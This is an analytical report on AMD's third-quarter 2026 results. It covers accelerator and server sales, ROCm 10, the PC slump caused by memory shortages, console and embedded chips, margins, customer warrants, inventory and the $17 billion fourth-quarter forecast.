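An analyst on the call put planned AMD deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts. Su replied that AMD already knew which data centers the GPUs would go to and had planned for land and power jointly with its customers. Such planning would make the deployments more likely, but the buildings and racks still have to be ready at the same time.

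### The MI350 Series and sales to China

AMD does not report revenue by GPU family, so the contribution of the older MI350 Series can only be estimated. Nearly all of the $2.8 billion in GPU revenue for the second quarter of 2026 must have come from the MI350 Series and earlier chips, because AMD had not yet begun volume shipments of the MI455X.

If sales of those older GPUs held steady, they made up at least 70% of accelerator revenue in the third quarter, and the MI455X brought in at most $1.1 billion. The new chip's share would be larger if customers cut their orders for the older GPUs while they waited for Helios, which is plausible because the MI455X is so much faster. But AMD had only part of the quarter to ship it, and customers were still using the MI350 Series for important work. Meta, for example, trains the models that rank and recommend posts on it. Older products therefore probably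 brought in most of the record Instinct revenue, with the MI455X supplying much of the growth over the second quarter.

Sales in China of the MI308, the GPU that led to AMD's $800 million export charge in 2025, are harder to assess. AMD had no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter of 2025, so any in the third quarter of 2026 would count entirely as year-over-year growth.

There is no confirmed figure for AMD's sales to China in the third quarter of 2026. AMD did not mention these sales in its revenue outlook for that quarter, or in the second-quarter outlook it published with its first-quarter results (AMD, 2026). In November 2025, it had said that its forecast excluded them. Since AMD had singled out these sales when they were in doubt, it would probably have done so again if it had been counting on a large amount. Chinese revenue was therefore most likely small or nil.

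### ROCm 10

ROCm is AMD's set of programming tools for Instinct GPUs. It includes compilers, which translate code into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines for common calculations. It competes with Nvidia's CUDA, which is older and familiar to more programmers. Weak software has long been a common criticism of AMD's accelerators, because a GPU with high rated performance can still run slowly if nobody has tuned the code for it.

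AMD released ROCm 10 in time for the third-quarter results. According to Eastmoney, Su said on the call that the software starts large groups of GPUs faster and helps long jobs withstand failures. Both improvements matter more for Helios than for single servers. A training job that runs for weeks on thousands of GPUs will almost certainly have a hardware fault.

ROCm 10 also includes ROCm.AI, a set of tools that use AI agents to tune other programs. The tools measure how a model runs, look for bottlenecks, rewrite parts of the code and check that the results are still correct. AMD says this can reduce weeks of engineering work to hours.

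At a July event, AMD claimed that ROCm.AI ran models 3.3 times as fast as ROCm 7 on the same hardware and trained them 2.4 times as fast, on average. Both figures are AMD's own and predate the November announcement of ROCm 10. In a live demonstration at the July event, the gain for one model, MiniMax M3, was 38%. That demonstration may have started from code that was already well tuned, but the smaller gain is a reason not to expect a threefold speedup for any particular customer.

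The closest thing to outside evidence is Anthropic's account, relayed by Su, that one engineer using Claude got Anthropic's latest model running on a rack of MI355X GPUs in a single weekend, with strong performance. This suggests that moving a model to AMD's chips has become much easier, at least for a company with excellent engineers and its own AI to help them. However, this is an anecdote about the older GPU, with no published speed to compare with Nvidia's.

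StorageReview similarly argues that AI developers and large cloud companies can fix problems in ROCm themselves, while ordinary businesses that need everything to work on delivery are still likely to choose Nvidia. This may not matter much for AMD over the next few quarters, since the big Helios orders come from the first group. But if one of those customers cut its spending, AMD would find it harder to replace the lost sales with orders from smaller customers.

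### Taalas and World Labs

AMD has also agreed to buy two AI companies. Taalas designs specialized chips for running trained models with very little delay, and AMD plans to use its technology across its products. World Labs, a startup led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, develops models that represent three-dimensional spaces. AMD agreed in September to pay $8.2 billion in stock for it, and Li is to become AMD's chief scientist. Neither purchase had closed when AMD reported its results on November 3, so neither contributed to third-quarter revenue. Su expected both to close by the end of the year.

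## PC, gaming and embedded chips

AI servers need so much memory that it has become scarce and expensive for other buyers, including PC and console makers. The boom that lifts AMD's Data Center segment therefore hurts its Client and Gaming segment. *AMD plans for a weaker PC market in 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a widening gap between AMD's businesses, with Embedded as a separate source of growth.

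### Ryzen processors

Client revenue, which comes from PC processors, rose 7% from a year earlier to $2.949 billion. AMD credited strong sales of Ryzen mobile processors, which go into laptops and small desktops. Desktop processors did not drive the gain, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026).

The 7% year-over-year growth in client revenue was a sharp slowdown from the 26% and 23% AMD reported for the first and second quarters of 2026. Client revenue also fell 4% from the second quarter to the third, when PC makers usually build up stock for the holidays.

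Business customers are the steadier part of this line. Su said that eight of the world's ten largest banks now use PCs with Ryzen PRO, the business version of the processor, according to Eastmoney. Those banks may still buy mostly other chips, so the figure indicates how widely companies accept Ryzen PRO rather than how many they buy. HP and Lenovo also launched their first business machines with the Ryzen AI Max PRO 400 series, which can run AI models with up to 300 billion parameters (weights) without a data center. A model of that size takes up about 150 GB even at four bits per weight, so these PCs need a lot of memory, which is now in short supply.

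### How the memory shortage reaches PC buyers

Every PC needs working memory, known as DRAM. The few companies that make most of the world's DRAM also make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI accelerators. The two products compete for the same factory capacity, and new factories take years to build. High-bandwidth memory also takes up more capacity per gigabyte. AI companies will pay a lot to avoid leaving accelerators idle, so memory makers have good reason to serve them first.

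AMD's own products add to the pressure. One Helios rack contains 31 TB of high-bandwidth memory, equal to the working memory of about 1,900 laptops with 16 GB each. The rack's 18 host processors also need ordinary memory.

PC makers then have to raise prices, sell machines with less memory, or accept less profit. Suppose memory and storage account for $100 of the cost of a $700 laptop, and their price doubles. Passing on the increase raises the laptop's price by 14%. The same $100 adds only 5% to a $2,000 workstation, so the shortage hurts cheap consumer PCs most. Some buyers will keep their old computer for another year, and AMD will lose those processor sales even though its own chip costs no more than before.

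Su gave much the same explanation on the November 3 call. Kovar quotes her as saying that "when component prices go up, it affects overall system pricing", and that consumer markets are likely to be more sensitive to this.

The slump has some benefit for AMD, since memory that PC makers do not buy can go into servers. GamesRadar+'s *AMD chief suggests it's good fewer people can afford RAM* quotes the remark that this will "free up more memory for server" use. AMD as a whole may even profit from the shift, but Client revenue does not benefit.

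Intel does not expect the memory shortage to improve in 2027, TechSpot reports, and the memory maker SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030. SK Hynix's date deserves some caution because the company benefits when customers believe that memory will stay scarce. Intel has no such motive, because the shortage reduces its PC sales.

### The PC slump in independent data

The research firm IDC counted 62.7 million PCs shipped worldwide in the third quarter, down 20.1% from 78.5 million a year earlier and 9.1% from the second quarter, according to Silva in *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026*. It was the worst third-quarter decline IDC has recorded, according to Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026). Lenovo, HP and Dell each shipped over 20% fewer machines than a year earlier.

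Two other estimates are slightly worse. EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026) gives 57 million units, and IANS's *Global PC shipments declines 22.4 pc to 55.4 million units in Q3* (2026) gives 55.4 million, the lowest count. The highest and lowest of all the estimates differ by more than 7 million units, probably because the counts include different kinds of machine, but the rates of decline are close.

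Weak demand only partly explains the 20% fall in PC shipments. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that supply constraints also held back shipments, and that PC makers and retailers had stocked up in the first half of the year, ahead of expected price increases. That stockpiling moved some third-quarter sales into the spring, so the fall in shipments probably overstates the fall in what people bought.

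AMD's Client revenue grew 7% while the PC market shrank by a fifth. If processor sales moved in line with PC shipments, AMD's market share multiplied by its revenue per processor rose by about a third (1.07 divided by 0.80 is 1.34). This estimate is rough because PC makers buy processors some time before they ship the finished machines, and the market total includes Apple's computers, which do not use AMD processors.

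AMD probably closed a good part of the gap by selling a larger proportion of expensive chips. Market share may explain some of the rest, since AMD reported continued gains for the first quarter of 2026. Rising memory prices also shift sales toward expensive PCs, which usually contain more expensive processors. This shift helps AMD's revenue for a while, but AMD cannot rely on it if the number of PCs sold keeps falling.

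Intel described the slump in similar terms a few days before AMD's results. EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026) reports that Intel's finance chief expects the slump to last through at least the first half of 2027. According to *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026), Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, down from $16.5 billion in the third quarter. Its data center revenue had just grown 78%, so the lower forecast suggests that Intel expects a substantial drop in PC chip revenue. *Intel Earnings* (Colello, 2026), an analysis from the investment research firm Morningstar, also attributes weak PC sales to higher memory prices.

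### Sell-in, sell-through and the plan for 2027

Su said PC sell-through slowed late in the third quarter and that AMD was "aligning sell-in with sell-through". Sell-in means AMD's sales to PC makers and distributors. AMD records revenue when it makes those sales, so in the short run it could keep revenue up by shipping more chips than end buyers want.

If AMD ships more processors than end buyers want, its sales would later fall by more than demand did. For example, if demand drops from 100 processors a week to 90 and AMD keeps shipping 100 a week for a thirteen-week quarter, its customers end up with 130 spare chips. To clear them over the next quarter, AMD can ship only 80 a week. Its sales would then be down 20% after a 10% fall in demand, and it may also have to discount chips that are getting old.

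Keeping the two in line means accepting lower revenue as soon as demand weakens. The slowdown came late in the third quarter, so most of the adjustment probably falls in the fourth. Outsiders can't easily check how well AMD has managed it. Client revenue fell 4% from the second quarter while PC shipments fell at least 9%. That gap might reflect better chips and a larger share of laptops, or some extra stock at PC makers, which would leave AMD with more to correct.

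AMD is planning for industry-wide PC shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. It uses this assumption to decide how many chips to order from its manufacturers and how much stock to hold. Su said she expected AMD to do better than the market, helped by new Ryzen processors and more business customers.

The assumption describes a deep slump because shipments are already falling, with IDC forecasting an 11.3% drop in 2026. Another fall of at least 10% would leave the market at least 20% smaller in 2027 than in 2025. To keep Client revenue flat, AMD would need a combined gain in share and revenue per processor of 11% if the market shrinks by 10%, or about 18% if it shrinks by 15%. Both are possible, given what AMD achieved in the third quarter, but offsetting the market's decline would take up most of its gains.

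AMD has become more pessimistic about PCs since the summer. In August, Su said that prices had "weighed on" consumer demand but that she was optimistic about the client market (Roach, 2026, *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year*). Three months later, she was planning for "a down year". AMD also has little to lose from a cautious PC plan while manufacturing capacity is scarce, since TSMC also makes its server chips and AMD can probably redirect some of its PC orders to them.

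### Console chips

Gaming revenue fell 40% from a year earlier to $773 million, mainly because of lower revenue from semi-custom chips, which usually combine a CPU and a GPU on one piece of silicon. Customers include Sony, for the PlayStation 5, and Microsoft, for the Xbox Series X and S. TechSpot also counts the chips in handheld gaming PCs, such as Valve's Steam Deck, as semi-custom.

A console maker keeps much the same design for an entire generation so that every game runs on every machine. AMD therefore cannot revive sales with a faster chip each year, as it can with Ryzen. Its console revenue depends on how many consoles Sony and Microsoft build. That number usually rises for a few years after launch, then falls because most interested players already own a console and others are waiting for the next one. The current generation went on sale six years ago, in November 2020.

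Su said that AMD expected the decline at this stage of the console cycle, whereas TechSpot puts more weight on expensive memory, which has raised console prices too. The cycle must be part of the explanation, because semi-custom revenue was already falling in the first quarter of 2026, when AMD reported solid demand for Radeon graphics cards, which also need memory. But the memory shortage probably makes the decline steeper. Console makers normally cut prices late in a generation to attract the remaining buyers, and expensive memory makes that very hard.

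The fall was also large partly because the third quarter of 2025 was unusually strong. AMD reported then that gaming revenue had risen 181% from a year earlier, which puts the third quarter of 2024 at about $460 million, well below the latest figure. AMD's console business has declined from a peak but has not collapsed, though a real recovery probably has to wait for new consoles.

### Radeon graphics cards

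Manufacturers build Radeon gaming GPUs into graphics cards and sell these through shops and PC makers, so AMD can win customers with new models or lower prices at any time. AMD's third-quarter revenue from gaming graphics fell from a year earlier, but sales of Radeon GPUs by distributors and retailers rose from the second quarter.

The two results are consistent. Revenue measures AMD's own sales, compared here with a strong quarter in 2025, while sell-through measures what gamers bought, compared with the second quarter of 2026. If shops sold more cards than they received, AMD could benefit when they restock. The increase in sell-through could equally be seasonal, or come from gamers buying before prices rose further. It is mildly encouraging for Radeon but has no bearing on consoles.

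AMD also sells a workstation version, Radeon AI PRO, for developers who want to run and adjust AI models on their own machines. Su said revenue from the product grew significantly from the second quarter and she expected strong growth to continue. Radeon AI PRO lets AMD sell graphics chips to people who care less about price than gamers do.

### Embedded chips

Embedded revenue was $1.109 billion, up 29% from a year earlier and 14% from the second quarter. An embedded chip works inside a larger machine and usually does the same job for years.

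Many of AMD's embedded chips are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), a product line it acquired with the chip company Xilinx in 2022. An ordinary processor runs a list of instructions on fixed circuits, whereas an FPGA contains a large grid of small logic blocks that the customer's engineers can connect as they choose. They can make it into a circuit that does one task very quickly, then alter the circuit if a technical standard changes. This suits aircraft makers and equipment manufacturers, who may need only a few thousand chips and could not justify the cost of designing their own. AMD also sells embedded versions of its ordinary processors, and chips that combine processors with programmable logic.

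Demand was strong in aerospace, cars, communications and industrial equipment, according to Eastmoney. This makes the recovery more convincing than if it had come from a few large orders.

Much of the growth is nevertheless a recovery from a weak period. Embedded revenue fell 3% in 2025, which AMD attributed to customers adjusting their inventories earlier in the year. They had too many chips and used them up before ordering more. Embedded revenue was still down 8% in the third quarter of 2025, which makes the latest growth look stronger. It then grew 3% in the fourth quarter and 6% in the first quarter of 2026, before growth reached 29%. AMD is trying to avoid a similar build-up of excess chips in PCs.

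Such a fast acceleration suggests that some customers are rebuilding inventories as well as meeting current needs. Restocking ends once inventories are restored, so AMD probably can't sustain 29% growth for long.

Design wins, in which customers choose AMD's chips for future products, are a better guide to the longer term. AMD expects its 2026 wins to exceed $18 billion, about five times the segment's 2025 revenue, but it will collect the money over many years, and only if the customers' products sell as planned.

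### What AMD expects in the fourth quarter

AMD's published fourth-quarter revenue forecast covers the whole company, so any outlook for PC, gaming and embedded chips must rely on executives' comments and last year's figures.

Su expected a "sub-seasonal" second half for Client, meaning weaker than usual for the time of year. Client revenue normally rises in the fourth quarter. AMD's full-year revenue and growth rates imply that it rose roughly 11% from the third quarter of 2025 to about $3.1 billion in the fourth. If it stayed at $2.949 billion this time, it would be about 4% lower than a year earlier. AMD's plan to match sell-in to slower sell-through makes a further decline more likely than a rise.

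In August, AMD expected Gaming revenue to keep falling, and it has since given no reason to expect a console rebound. The year-over-year decline should still shrink, because revenue had already dropped to a little over $800 million by the fourth quarter of 2025.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time* reports that AMD's client and gaming business faces double-digit declines going into 2027. These could be declines in AMD's revenue or in the PC shipments it assumes. If these are year-over-year revenue declines, client and gaming revenue would be at most about $3.5 billion in the fourth quarter, down from $3.722 billion in the third.

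Embedded has the best outlook of the three. S&P Global reported in August that the business should maintain strong double-digit growth in the second half of 2026. Its revenue was only $950 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, so it would grow 17% year over year even if it only matched its third-quarter revenue.

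## Margins, profit and cash

Su called the third quarter the largest and most profitable in AMD's history, Eastmoney reports. Profit grew much faster than revenue, and Data Center's profit rose by more than the whole company's because PC and gaming chips earned less than a year earlier. However, free cash flow reportedly fell by almost two-thirds, most likely because AMD spent billions of dollars on chips and parts it had not yet sold.

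### From revenue to earnings per share

AMD's GAAP gross profit was about $7.2 billion on revenue of $13.377 billion. After about $4.4 billion of operating expenses, operating income was $2.832 billion. On a non-GAAP basis, gross profit was about $7.5 billion and operating expenses were about $3.6 billion.

The GAAP gross margin is lower mainly because AMD counts part of its acquisition amortization as a product cost.

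The table compares the quarter with the same quarter of 2025, using the results AMD published at the time and Blackwood's figures for 2026.

| | GAAP, Q3 2025 | GAAP, Q3 2026 | Non-GAAP, Q3 2025 | Non-GAAP, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 52% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Operating income | $1.3 billion | $2.832 billion | $2.2 billion | $3.923 billion |
| Net income | $1.2 billion | $2.428 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.471 billion |
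| Diluted earnings per share | $0.75 | $1.46 | $1.20 | $2.09 |

Revenue rose 45% from a year earlier, while non-GAAP operating income rose 75%. If operating income had grown only as fast as revenue, it would have reached about $3.24 billion, some $680 million less than AMD reported. Gross margin rose 1.9 percentage points, which accounts for roughly $250 million of the difference. The other $430 million or so came from operating expenses, which grew by about 30% and so fell from 30% of revenue to 27%.

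Hu, the finance chief, calls this effect operating leverage. Designing a processor costs AMD about the same whether it sells one million or two million, so extra sales add more to profit than to costs. AMD turned about 41 cents of each additional dollar of revenue into non-GAAP operating income, compared with an average of 24 cents per dollar a year earlier. If sales fell, AMD would still have to pay its engineers, so profit would shrink faster than revenue.

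AMD's non-GAAP net income was $3.471 billion, or $2.09 a share on roughly 1.66 billion shares. Its fixed non-GAAP tax rate of 13% implies a tax charge of about $520 million and about $67 million of income beyond operating income, probably interest on its cash. Earnings per share rose 74% while net income rose 77%, because the number of shares grew by nearly 2%.

GAAP net income rose 95% from a year earlier but only 6% from the second quarter, even though GAAP operating income rose 42% from the second quarter. Because operating income already accounts for operating costs, the gap must come from tax, investments and the revaluation of warrants that AMD has granted to customers.

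### Profit by segment

Data Center earned 74% of the three segments' combined operating profit, up from 48% a year earlier. The profit figures below are in millions of dollars. Embedded's profit for 2025 is an estimate based on the 60% growth that 凤凰网 reports.

| | Profit, Q3 2025 | Profit, Q3 2026 | Margin, Q3 2025 | Margin, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 1,074 | 2,882 | 25% | 34% |
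| Client and Gaming | 867 | 573 | 21% | 15% |
| Embedded | about 283 | 453 | 33% | 41% |
| All three | about 2,224 | 3,908 | 24% | 29% |

The Data Center segment's profit rose by $1.808 billion on $4.205 billion of additional revenue, so AMD kept 43 cents of each extra dollar. It also kept 43 cents of each extra dollar between the second and third quarters of 2026, when MI455X shipments began. The launch therefore did not visibly hurt the segment's profitability, though the MI455X was still a small part of sales.

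Server processors probably contributed most to the higher margin. On the earlier estimates, AMD earned about 30% more revenue per processor than a year before, which added roughly $1.1 billion to the quarter's revenue. Not all of that was profit, because chips with more cores cost more to make, but raising the price of the same chip adds almost nothing to AMD's costs. Even if only half of the $1.1 billion were profit, it would account for nearly a third of Data Center's profit gain.

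AMD does not publish separate profits for server processors and accelerators. Accelerators probably have the lower gross margin because each one needs a lot of high-bandwidth memory, which AMD has to buy. Eastmoney lists the rising cost of that memory as a pressure on profit. AMD expects its non-GAAP gross margin to slip to about 55% in the fourth quarter, when it plans to ship many more Helios racks.

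In Client and Gaming, profit fell by $294 million on a revenue decline of only $326 million. Lost console sales are unlikely to explain the whole drop in profit. If each dollar of revenue that Gaming lost or Client gained had changed profit by 40 cents, segment profit would have fallen by about $130 million. The remaining $160 million or so must come from higher costs, lower prices or a less profitable mix of products.

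Most of the fall in Client and Gaming's earnings came before the third quarter. The segment earned $582 million in the second quarter, almost the same as in the third, and its margin stayed at about 15%. AMD says it is focusing on business PCs and expensive consumer models and avoiding price wars over cheap PCs. That should protect the segment's margin more than its sales volume. A further 20% fall in its earnings would cost AMD about $115 million a quarter, or 3% of its segments' combined earnings.

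Embedded has the highest margin of the three segments, and its profit grew by about 67 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Its customers cannot easily switch suppliers once they have designed a chip into a machine. AMD already had the engineers and designs it needed, so the recovery in orders added little to its costs.

Embedded's 41% margin leaves out amortization from the Xilinx purchase. AMD's amortization on all its acquisitions was $544 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than Embedded earned in the third quarter. The margin is therefore a poor guide to whether buying Xilinx has paid off, though it gives a good idea of what AMD makes on each additional chip.

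### How customer warrants work

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. AMD has granted very large warrants to OpenAI and Meta, two of its main accelerator customers, with an exercise price of one cent per share. The shares are in effect free, but the customers can get them only after buying enough GPUs and meeting other conditions.

The first grant was part of the 6-gigawatt agreement that AMD and OpenAI announced in October 2025. OpenAI received a warrant for up to 160 million shares. The warrant vests in stages, meaning that OpenAI gains the right to each block of shares only when it has met the conditions for that block:

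- OpenAI has to buy and deploy the GPUs. The first block vests with the first gigawatt, and the last requires all six.
- AMD's share price has to reach a series of targets, which rise to $600 for the last block.
- OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones before it can exercise its right to the shares.

Meta received a similar warrant in February 2026. AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the same maximum of 160 million shares and the same one-cent price. Vesting again depends on GPU purchases and AMD's share price.

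The two warrants give AMD's customers a reason to want it to succeed. AMD's shares traded at about $165 just before the OpenAI announcement, so 160 million of them were worth roughly $26 billion. At $500 a share, they would be worth $80 billion. A customer that helps AMD become a credible rival to Nvidia gains from the higher share price as well as from having a second supplier.

The warrants would dilute existing shareholders. If both vested in full, AMD would issue 320 million new shares, adding about 19% to the roughly 1.66 billion it used to calculate third-quarter earnings per share. Today's shareholders would then own about 84% of the company. With the larger share count, third-quarter non-GAAP earnings would be about $1.75 per share instead of $2.09.

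That comparison makes the warrants look worse than they are, because AMD would issue all the shares only if it sold 12 gigawatts of GPUs. To raise earnings per share despite the new shares, the two agreements would need to increase AMD's total profit by at least 19%. That seems a small increase for orders of this size, unless OpenAI and Meta would have bought most of the GPUs anyway.

### How a warrant can reduce revenue

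US accounting rules generally treat shares a company gives a customer as a discount on the customer's purchases. AMD estimates the warrant's value at the grant date and deducts it from revenue as the customer makes the purchases that earn the shares.

Suppose a customer pays $20 billion for GPUs and earns AMD shares that were worth $1 billion at the grant date. AMD receives $20 billion in cash but reports $19 billion of revenue, because it deducts the $1 billion value of the shares. If the GPUs cost $10 billion to make, the deduction also lowers the order's gross margin from 50% to 47%.

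AMD bases the deduction from revenue on the warrant's value at the grant date, so a later rise in AMD's share price does not increase it. The warrant is worth less then than the shares it covers because the customer might never meet all the conditions, and the high share-price targets reduce its value further. The deduction can still change if AMD revises its estimate of how many shares the customer will earn through purchases.

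The deduction probably had little effect, if any, on third-quarter revenue, since OpenAI and Meta had only just begun to install Helios racks. It should grow as they buy more, and could then make AMD's accelerator revenue and gross margin look weaker than the cash from the same orders would suggest.

### The $1.097 billion revaluation

If a warrant's terms meet the accounting tests for equity, the company records it as equity and values it only once. Otherwise, the company records it as a liability and must estimate its value again at the end of each quarter, because a right to receive shares becomes more expensive to honor when the share price rises.

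For example, a company might have a warrant liability of $2 billion at the end of June. If its share price rises and the warrant is worth $2.5 billion at the end of September, it records a $500 million loss, so good news that raises the share price can lower GAAP profit. If the share price then falls and the warrant's value returns to $2 billion, the company records a $500 million gain. It neither pays nor receives any cash in either quarter.

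AMD recorded a $1.097 billion change in the value of its customer warrant liabilities in the third quarter, apparently below operating income. The similar $1.091 billion difference between GAAP and non-GAAP operating income is probably a coincidence. That difference was $1.104 billion in the second quarter, when stock-based compensation, amortization and a few small items explained all of it. Those costs recur every quarter, so the third-quarter difference is too small to include the warrant change as well.

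Neither Blackwood nor Eastmoney specifies whether the change was a gain or a loss. AMD's totals offer some evidence:

- **If it was a loss**, operating income plus about $67 million of other income, minus the $1.097 billion, leaves $1.8 billion. AMD's net income was $2.428 billion, so it must have had more than $600 million of other gains or tax benefits.
- **If it was a gain**, the same calculation gives almost $4 billion. AMD must then have had nearly $1.6 billion of taxes and other losses. Tax at ordinary rates would explain about half of that at most.

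A loss on the warrants seems more likely. It fits the weak growth in net income between the second and third quarters, and gains on stakes in other technology companies are more plausible during an AI boom than large losses. AMD also had some other gain or tax benefit in the second quarter, when its GAAP net income of $2.297 billion exceeded its operating income of $1.990 billion. But that made second-quarter net income unusually high, so the slow growth that followed is weak evidence of a loss on the warrants.

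The change is less alarming than its size suggests. If AMD carried one fully earned warrant for 160 million shares as a liability, a $7 move in its share price would change the liability by about $1.1 billion. The recorded liability probably covers much less than the two warrants' full potential value, so similar or larger changes could occur in later quarters, especially as customers earn more of the shares.

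Eastmoney reports that the revaluation has no effect on AMD's non-GAAP results or free cash flow. Leaving it out makes sense for judging how well AMD sells chips, since changes in the share price would otherwise obscure this. But the dilution is real, and readers who look only at non-GAAP profit could miss it until the new shares enter the share count. Blackwood sensibly advises analysts to use both GAAP and non-GAAP figures.

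### Investing in customers

Besides granting warrants, AMD has agreed to put $1 billion in cash into Meta and $5 billion into Anthropic, both of which buy its GPUs. Critics of such arrangements across the AI industry argue that suppliers are financing their own sales, since a chipmaker gives an AI company money or shares, the company buys chips, and the chipmaker reports revenue that it partly funded.

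Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel set a discouraging precedent around 2000, when they lent young network operators money to buy their equipment. The loans made demand look stronger than it was. When many of the operators failed, the equipment makers lost the money they had lent and future orders.

The warrants carry less of this risk than those loans did. OpenAI and Meta have to buy GPUs before they earn any shares, so AMD does not hand over cash in advance. If a customer runs out of money and stops buying, the remaining shares do not vest. AMD would lose the expected sales, but it would have no bad loan to write off.

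Some circularity remains, because a customer could sell the shares it has earned and spend the proceeds on more GPUs. If OpenAI's warrant vested in six equal parts, one for each gigawatt, each part would be worth about $13 billion at $500 a share. A gigawatt of Helios racks would cost at most about $24 billion at the reported price, so selling one part could pay for more than half of a later one-gigawatt order. A fall in AMD's share price would reduce that funding just when investors had become less willing to fund AI companies in other ways.

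The criticism is weak in Meta's case. Meta earns large profits from advertising and can pay for its own data centers, and $1 billion is less than 1% of what 6 gigawatts of Helios racks might cost. The investment could strengthen the partnership, but Meta hardly needs it to buy AMD's products. The $5 billion for Anthropic deserves more attention because it is larger and Anthropic relies more on outside investors. But Anthropic has other suppliers and would gain little by installing GPUs that did not work well.

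Repeat orders beyond the agreements, or large orders from customers without financial ties to AMD, would be stronger evidence that customers will keep buying when AMD offers no new shares or investment. Orders for the first gigawatts do not show this, because the warrants cover them.

### Why cash lagged behind profit

Free cash flow is the cash a company gets from its operations minus what it spends on property and equipment. It can fall while profit rises because companies record costs and payments at different times. When AMD pays a manufacturer for a chip, the cash leaves immediately, but the cost reduces profit only when AMD sells the chip. Until then, the chip counts as inventory, an asset.

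AMD's inventory reached $11.5 billion at the end of the third quarter, according to Eastmoney, which attributes the increase mainly to preparation for data center sales. Inventory was $8.468 billion on June 27, according to AMD's second-quarter report, so it rose by about $3 billion, or 36%, in thirteen weeks. It had risen by only $548 million in the first half of the year.

That $3 billion equals 87% of the quarter's non-GAAP net income. AMD probably also had more money tied up in unpaid customer bills, which totaled $7.281 billion at the end of June, or 63% of second-quarter revenue. If customers took as long to pay in the third quarter, that total rose by almost $1.2 billion.

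Together, these two items would have used about $4.2 billion, more than the $3.471 billion of non-GAAP profit. AMD could still have had positive free cash flow if it had not yet paid for some of the new inventory. Manufacturers and memory makers often give large customers several weeks to pay. Paying later would raise AMD's third-quarter cash flow but lower its fourth-quarter cash flow.

The decline in free cash flow also looks worse because the year-earlier figure was unusually high. In November 2025, AMD called its third-quarter free cash flow a record.

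Whether $11.5 billion is too much inventory depends on how much AMD is about to sell, so the table compares inventory with the following quarter's revenue, in billions of dollars. The September 2025 figure comes from the quarterly report AMD filed at the time.

| Date | Inventory | Revenue in the next quarter | Inventory as a share of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 27, 2025 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 71% |
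| December 27, 2025 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 77% |
| June 27, 2026 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 63% |
| September 26, 2026 | 11.5 | 17.0 (forecast) | 68% |

By this measure, AMD's inventory is normal for a company about to sell $17 billion of products. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, inventory would be high, at 86% of revenue.

The increase in inventory is some evidence that AMD believes its own forecast, since it has spent money on the parts. It is weaker evidence that customers will take delivery on time, because a shortage of any one part for Helios racks can leave AMD holding expensive stocks of the others. Higher memory prices also raise the value of inventory, even if the number of chips stays the same.

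AI chips lose value quickly when a better generation arrives. If a customer's data center opened a few months late, AMD could probably sell the GPUs to someone else while demand exceeds supply. A long delay or a sudden drop in demand would be more serious. Unsold accelerators can quickly turn into a loss, as they did in 2025, when AMD took an $800 million charge on the MI308.

AMD can afford the current buildup. It had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, up from $10.6 billion in December and $7.2 billion in September 2025. The planned investments in Meta and Anthropic would take $6 billion, nearly half of the June total, but would not reduce free cash flow because they are neither operating costs nor equipment purchases. AMD is paying for World Labs in stock, which saves cash but increases the share count.

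Cash flow may stay weak for a while even if AMD meets its forecast. Eastmoney expects stockpiling and capital spending to keep using cash. If unpaid bills are the same share of revenue as in June, customers would owe AMD about $10.7 billion after a $17 billion quarter, about $2.3 billion more than the estimate for the end of September. AMD would collect that money in early 2027, while already buying parts for the next round of orders.

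## Which businesses account for the $17 billion forecast

AMD's fourth-quarter forecast is $3.62 billion above its third-quarter revenue. Accelerators probably account for most of that increase and server processors for a smaller part, while sales of PC and gaming chips seem likely to fall. AMD did not give a dollar forecast for each business, so the breakdown below combines the company total with executives' comments on the November 3 call and the earlier estimates of server and accelerator revenue.

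### The forecast and analysts' estimates

AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, or $16.49 billion to $17.51 billion. The midpoint is 27% above the third quarter of 2026 and 66% above the fourth quarter of 2025.

Analysts had expected less than $17 billion. LSEG's average estimate was $16.2 billion, according to *AMD expects to outsell Intel for the first time* (Dina, 2026), and Bloomberg's was $16.3 billion, according to *AMD Forecasts $17 Billion Quarter as Data-Center Growth Counters PC Slump* (EconoTimes, 2026). The midpoint of AMD's forecast is 4% to 5% higher than these averages, and the bottom of its range exceeds both. The forecast was therefore a bigger surprise than the third-quarter result, which beat LSEG's estimate by 2.2%.

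AMD's forecast range is $510 million on either side of the midpoint, up from $300 million in the August forecast. As a percentage, it is about the same as in November 2025, when AMD allowed $300 million either way on a forecast of $9.6 billion. The wider range is therefore no sign that AMD considers this quarter unusually uncertain, even though much of the growth has to come from a product that has only just begun to ship.

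### Is the fourth quarter of 2025 a fair comparison?

MI308 sales to China could distort the 66% growth rate. AMD left them out of its guidance for the fourth quarter of 2025, and revenue was about $670 million above the midpoint. Some of that excess may have come from China.

If Chinese sales accounted for all of the revenue above AMD's guidance in the year-earlier quarter, revenue without them would have been $9.6 billion, and the $17 billion forecast would be 77% higher than that. This probably overstates the Chinese sales, since AMD tends to beat its guidance anyway. If the new forecast includes few or no Chinese sales, those in the year-earlier quarter would make AMD's growth look slower than it is.

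The sequential comparison largely avoids this problem, because Chinese sales were probably small or nil in the third quarter of 2026. It also better shows what has to change within a single quarter.

### How much Data Center has to supply

PC, gaming and embedded chips together brought in $4.831 billion in the third quarter. If they bring in the same amount in the fourth, Data Center has to supply the remaining $12.17 billion of the $17 billion forecast, 42% more than its third-quarter revenue of $8.546 billion.

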